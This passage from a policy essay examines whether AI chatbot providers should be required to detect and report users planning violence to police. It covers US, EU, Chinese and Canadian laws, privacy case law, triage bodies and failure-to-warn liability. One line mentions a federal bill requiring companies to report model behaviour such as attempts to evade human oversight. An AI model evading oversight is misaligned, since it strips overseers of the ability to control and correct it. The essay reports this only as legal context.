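| US emergency exception | No | No, but it may | In force |
| US law on child abuse material | No | Yes, once it actually knows | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | No general duty | Yes, if it learns of a suspected crime threatening life or safety | In force, but unclear for chatbots |
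| China's generative AI measures, Article 14 | The article applies to what the provider discovers | Yes, for any illegal use | In force |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | The chatbot must recognise a stated intention | No, but guidelines will say when it should | In committee |
| California's AB 1988 | Yes, for credible crisis expressions | No, but its policy may include this | In the state Senate in May 2026 |

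None of the American, Canadian or European texts requires a chatbot provider both to look for people who plan violence and to report them. The laws that require reports let the company decide whether to look, and the bills that require detection let it decide whether to report. The constitutional problem with compulsory searches gives American legislators a good reason to keep the two duties separate, but doing so could let a company detect a threat, show the user a crisis number and do nothing else.

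Most other American bills do not deal with police reports. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Common Chatbot Provisions*, sorted the contents of state and federal chatbot bills into six groups, including transparency, age checks and data protection, but none of the six was reporting to the police. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington have enacted rules for companion chatbots, and describes crisis help for users who mention self-harm as a common requirement. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and impose a general duty of care on AI companies.

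Bills about "AI reporting" often concern incidents rather than suspicious activity by users. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general American duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it caused concrete harm. One federal bill would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. None of these rules would have identified the angry man, because the chatbot he used may have behaved well.

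Prosecutors have asked AI companies to act voluntarily. On 3 December 2026, a coalition of state and local prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others about gun violence, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). *New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026) reports that New York's district attorneys want human review of high-risk conversations and emergency referrals when warranted. OpenAI and Anthropic already do both to some extent, so the letters may matter more to companies that do neither.

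### Private conversations

In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots*, Geist compares a conversation with a chatbot to a search query, an email or a text message. Canada's earlier Online Harms Act, which never passed, exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for most harmful content. The government had added these safeguards after a 2021 proposal for proactive monitoring and rapid reports to the police was widely criticized. Bill C-34 keeps the rule against compulsory searches, but its exemption for private messages covers social media and other online services, not chatbots.

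The relevant difference between a chatbot and an email service is that the chatbot provider's own model takes part in the conversation. If the angry man asks when the car park empties, the model may help him find out. This gives the provider a stronger reason to check for danger than a company that only carries messages between two people, but not an equally strong reason to report everything it finds.

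Hannaford relies on two Canadian Supreme Court decisions. In *R. v. Duarte* (1990), the court held that the state cannot use intermediaries to get around the limits on secret surveillance. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), it held that police need a warrant to obtain an internet subscriber's details, even if the company is willing to hand them over. The police in *Spencer* had asked for the information, whereas an AI provider makes a referral on its own initiative. That distinction weakens as the government dictates more of what a provider must look for and send. Department of Justice Canada's review, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists the right against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages, although a law can engage a right without violating it.

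Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, also expects people to confide less in chatbots if they fear being reported to the police. Some of this effect may already exist, since OpenAI and Anthropic report some users to the police. A duty to report only serious threats might add little to it, but a broad or vague duty could add much more, because users would not know which remarks might be reported.

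De Mello Barreto suggests two safeguards beyond limits on what the software may flag and how long companies keep the data. Independent boards could check that monitoring does not gradually spread to lesser harms, and users could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their conversations. The right to sue would do little for people who never learned that a company had reported them. A law could require someone to tell them once an investigation had ended.

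### Ambiguous tips and police visits

Diab objects mainly that an AI company has only fragments of language and lacks the background information that professional threat assessors use. A company facing a penalty would pass its uncertain cases to the police, who would have to gather the missing context.

The shooter at Tumbler Ridge is Diab's main example. Police had visited her home several times over her mental health and had once seized guns there, which they later returned to their lawful owner. OpenAI knew only what she had typed. This also supports reporting, because neither the police file nor the chat was conclusive and only a report could have brought them together. Diab might reply that the police already knew enough to worry and that one more uncertain warning would have changed little. That would have depended on whether the messages revealed something new, such as a plan to use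 guns against other people.

The risk of flooding the police with reports depends heavily on the penalty for missing a threat. Bill C-34 allows penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, which is C$1.2 billion for a company with revenue of C$40 billion. If Parliament attached such a penalty to every missed threat, companies would probably report almost anyone who frightened a reviewer, as banks do in Takáts's model. The bill avoids this by letting companies decide whether to report, and it gives them a defence if they took proper care to comply with their other duties. The Logic quotes Laidlaw as saying that any legal threshold would have to be set "very narrowly".

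Even a small number of reports can do harm. Van Dort discusses OpenAI's concern that police might turn up to investigate people who have broken no law. An unexpected visit can frighten someone and escalate into violence, and the danger may be greater if the person is in a mental health crisis.

Police visits do more good than harm only if the reports are precise enough. If one visit in 10,000 ends with the police killing someone by mistake and one in 1,000 prevents a murder, 10,000 visits save ten lives and end one. If a broader duty makes the reports ten times less precise, the same number of visits saves one life and ends one, and wastes thousands of days of police time. The police can improve this ratio by first checking their records, telephoning or sending a mental health worker. In the angry man's case, they could start by asking the manager whether he had received any threats.

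### Firms that choose not to look

De Mello Barreto warns that a duty to report known dangers gives companies a reason to avoid learning about them. The provider in the example would have had nothing to report if it had never run the software that flagged the man. The direct remedy is to require providers to look for dangers, but in the United States this raises the constitutional problem with compulsory searches.

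Weaker measures could still help. Canada's section 58 would reveal which companies had no criteria for calling the police, and journalists and customers could ask why. Regulators could test services with realistic accounts, just as the draft European Biotech Act would use test purchases to check DNA suppliers. Governments could also refuse to buy AI services from companies that do not monitor for serious misuse.

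The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* warns against making reports the first priority, because doing so raises privacy concerns and neglects how companies design their products. It recommends risk assessments, published plans for reducing risks and independent enforcement. Safer design would also apply to users whom no reviewer notices. For example, a chatbot could refuse to help the angry man plan around the car park's hours without two reviewers having to agree about him. But he could still learn the hours by watching the car park, and only a report could warn the manager.

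### An independent triage body

Several people have proposed putting an expert body between providers and the police. In Van Dort's version, providers would send a tipline the content that their algorithms had flagged as a serious threat, and experts would decide whether to involve the police. Diab compares such a body to the Canadian agency that receives banks' suspicious transaction reports and decides which to pass on.

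If providers sent every automatic flag, the filter in the earlier example would produce about 1.2 million cases a week, more than any group of experts could assess. Providers would have to review the flags first, so a triage body would not relieve them of the difficult decisions as fully as Van Dort hopes.

Diab objects that such a body would still work from fragments of conversation. If the law let its experts check police records and gun licences, they could do much better than the providers' reviewers.

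Suppose that providers send a Canadian triage body 20,000 cases a year, ten of which involve someone who will attack. With access to those records, the experts pass on nine of the ten and 2% of the rest. The police then receive about 409 cases, of which about 2% are dangerous, instead of 20,000 cases, of which 0.05% are. At two hours per case, triage would take 40,000 hours a year, or roughly 22 full-time staff. That is affordable, but providers would still need to call the police directly about threats too urgent to wait in the queue, such as an attack planned for the next day.

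A central body could also match bans across companies and tell providers which reports had been useful. But it would create a government file of troubling private conversations, mostly from harmless people. The body should therefore delete dismissed cases after a fixed period, one long enough to let it connect a second report with the first.

Under Bill C-34, the Digital Safety Commission would write the guidelines, and companies would send their reports to the RCMP. The Commission's mandate does not include assessing individual threats. Diab would rather have governments negotiate voluntary standards with each provider. In March 2026, OpenAI promised Canada's AI minister that it would review past cases under its new criteria, which addresses a weakness in its earlier letter. A voluntary agreement can take effect sooner than a law, but a company can abandon it, and the companies that monitor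 least have the least reason to sign.

### Lawsuits over a failure to warn

Courts may create a duty to report before legislators do. The committee analysis of AB 1988 describes a wave of lawsuits from families who allege that chatbots contributed substantially to relatives' suicides or to killings. According to KOA's *AI Report* (2026), Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI for allegedly aiding violent acts. These claims concern what a chatbot did to help or encourage someone. In a failure-to-warn claim, a victim's family would instead argue that the company knew enough about the danger to tell somebody, and the claim could succeed even if the chatbot had refused to help.

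American courts do not usually hold one person responsible for failing to stop another's crime, but they make exceptions for some relationships. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and then released him. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

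The angry man may have told the chatbot as much as a patient would tell a therapist, and his manager is easy to identify. But a therapist has professional training and meets a limited number of patients in person, while the provider has hundreds of millions of users and its employees may never have read most of their conversations. A court could decide that the relationship begins when a reviewer opens the file. That would protect companies from liability for messages nobody had read, but it would also give companies another reason not to read users' messages.

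The threat of a large award can also work like one of Takáts's excessive fines. Suppose a report costs the provider $100 in staff time, and the provider expects to pay $50 million whenever a user it reviewed but did not report kills someone. Reporting is then cheaper if the chance of a killing is more than

$100 / $50,000,000 = 1 in 500,000

If one in ten million users is an attacker, as in the earlier example, a warning sign only has to be 20 times as common among attackers as among other users to bring someone to that level. An unusual interest in past shootings might be enough. The provider would save money by reporting people who were almost certainly harmless, and the police would bear most of the cost.

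California has since narrowed the duty for therapists to cases where a patient has told the therapist of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police is protected from liability. A similar rule for AI providers would cover explicit threats and give companies a clear way to meet their duty. It would not cover someone who was learning to make a weapon but had not threatened an identifiable victim, so legislators would need a separate rule for that case.
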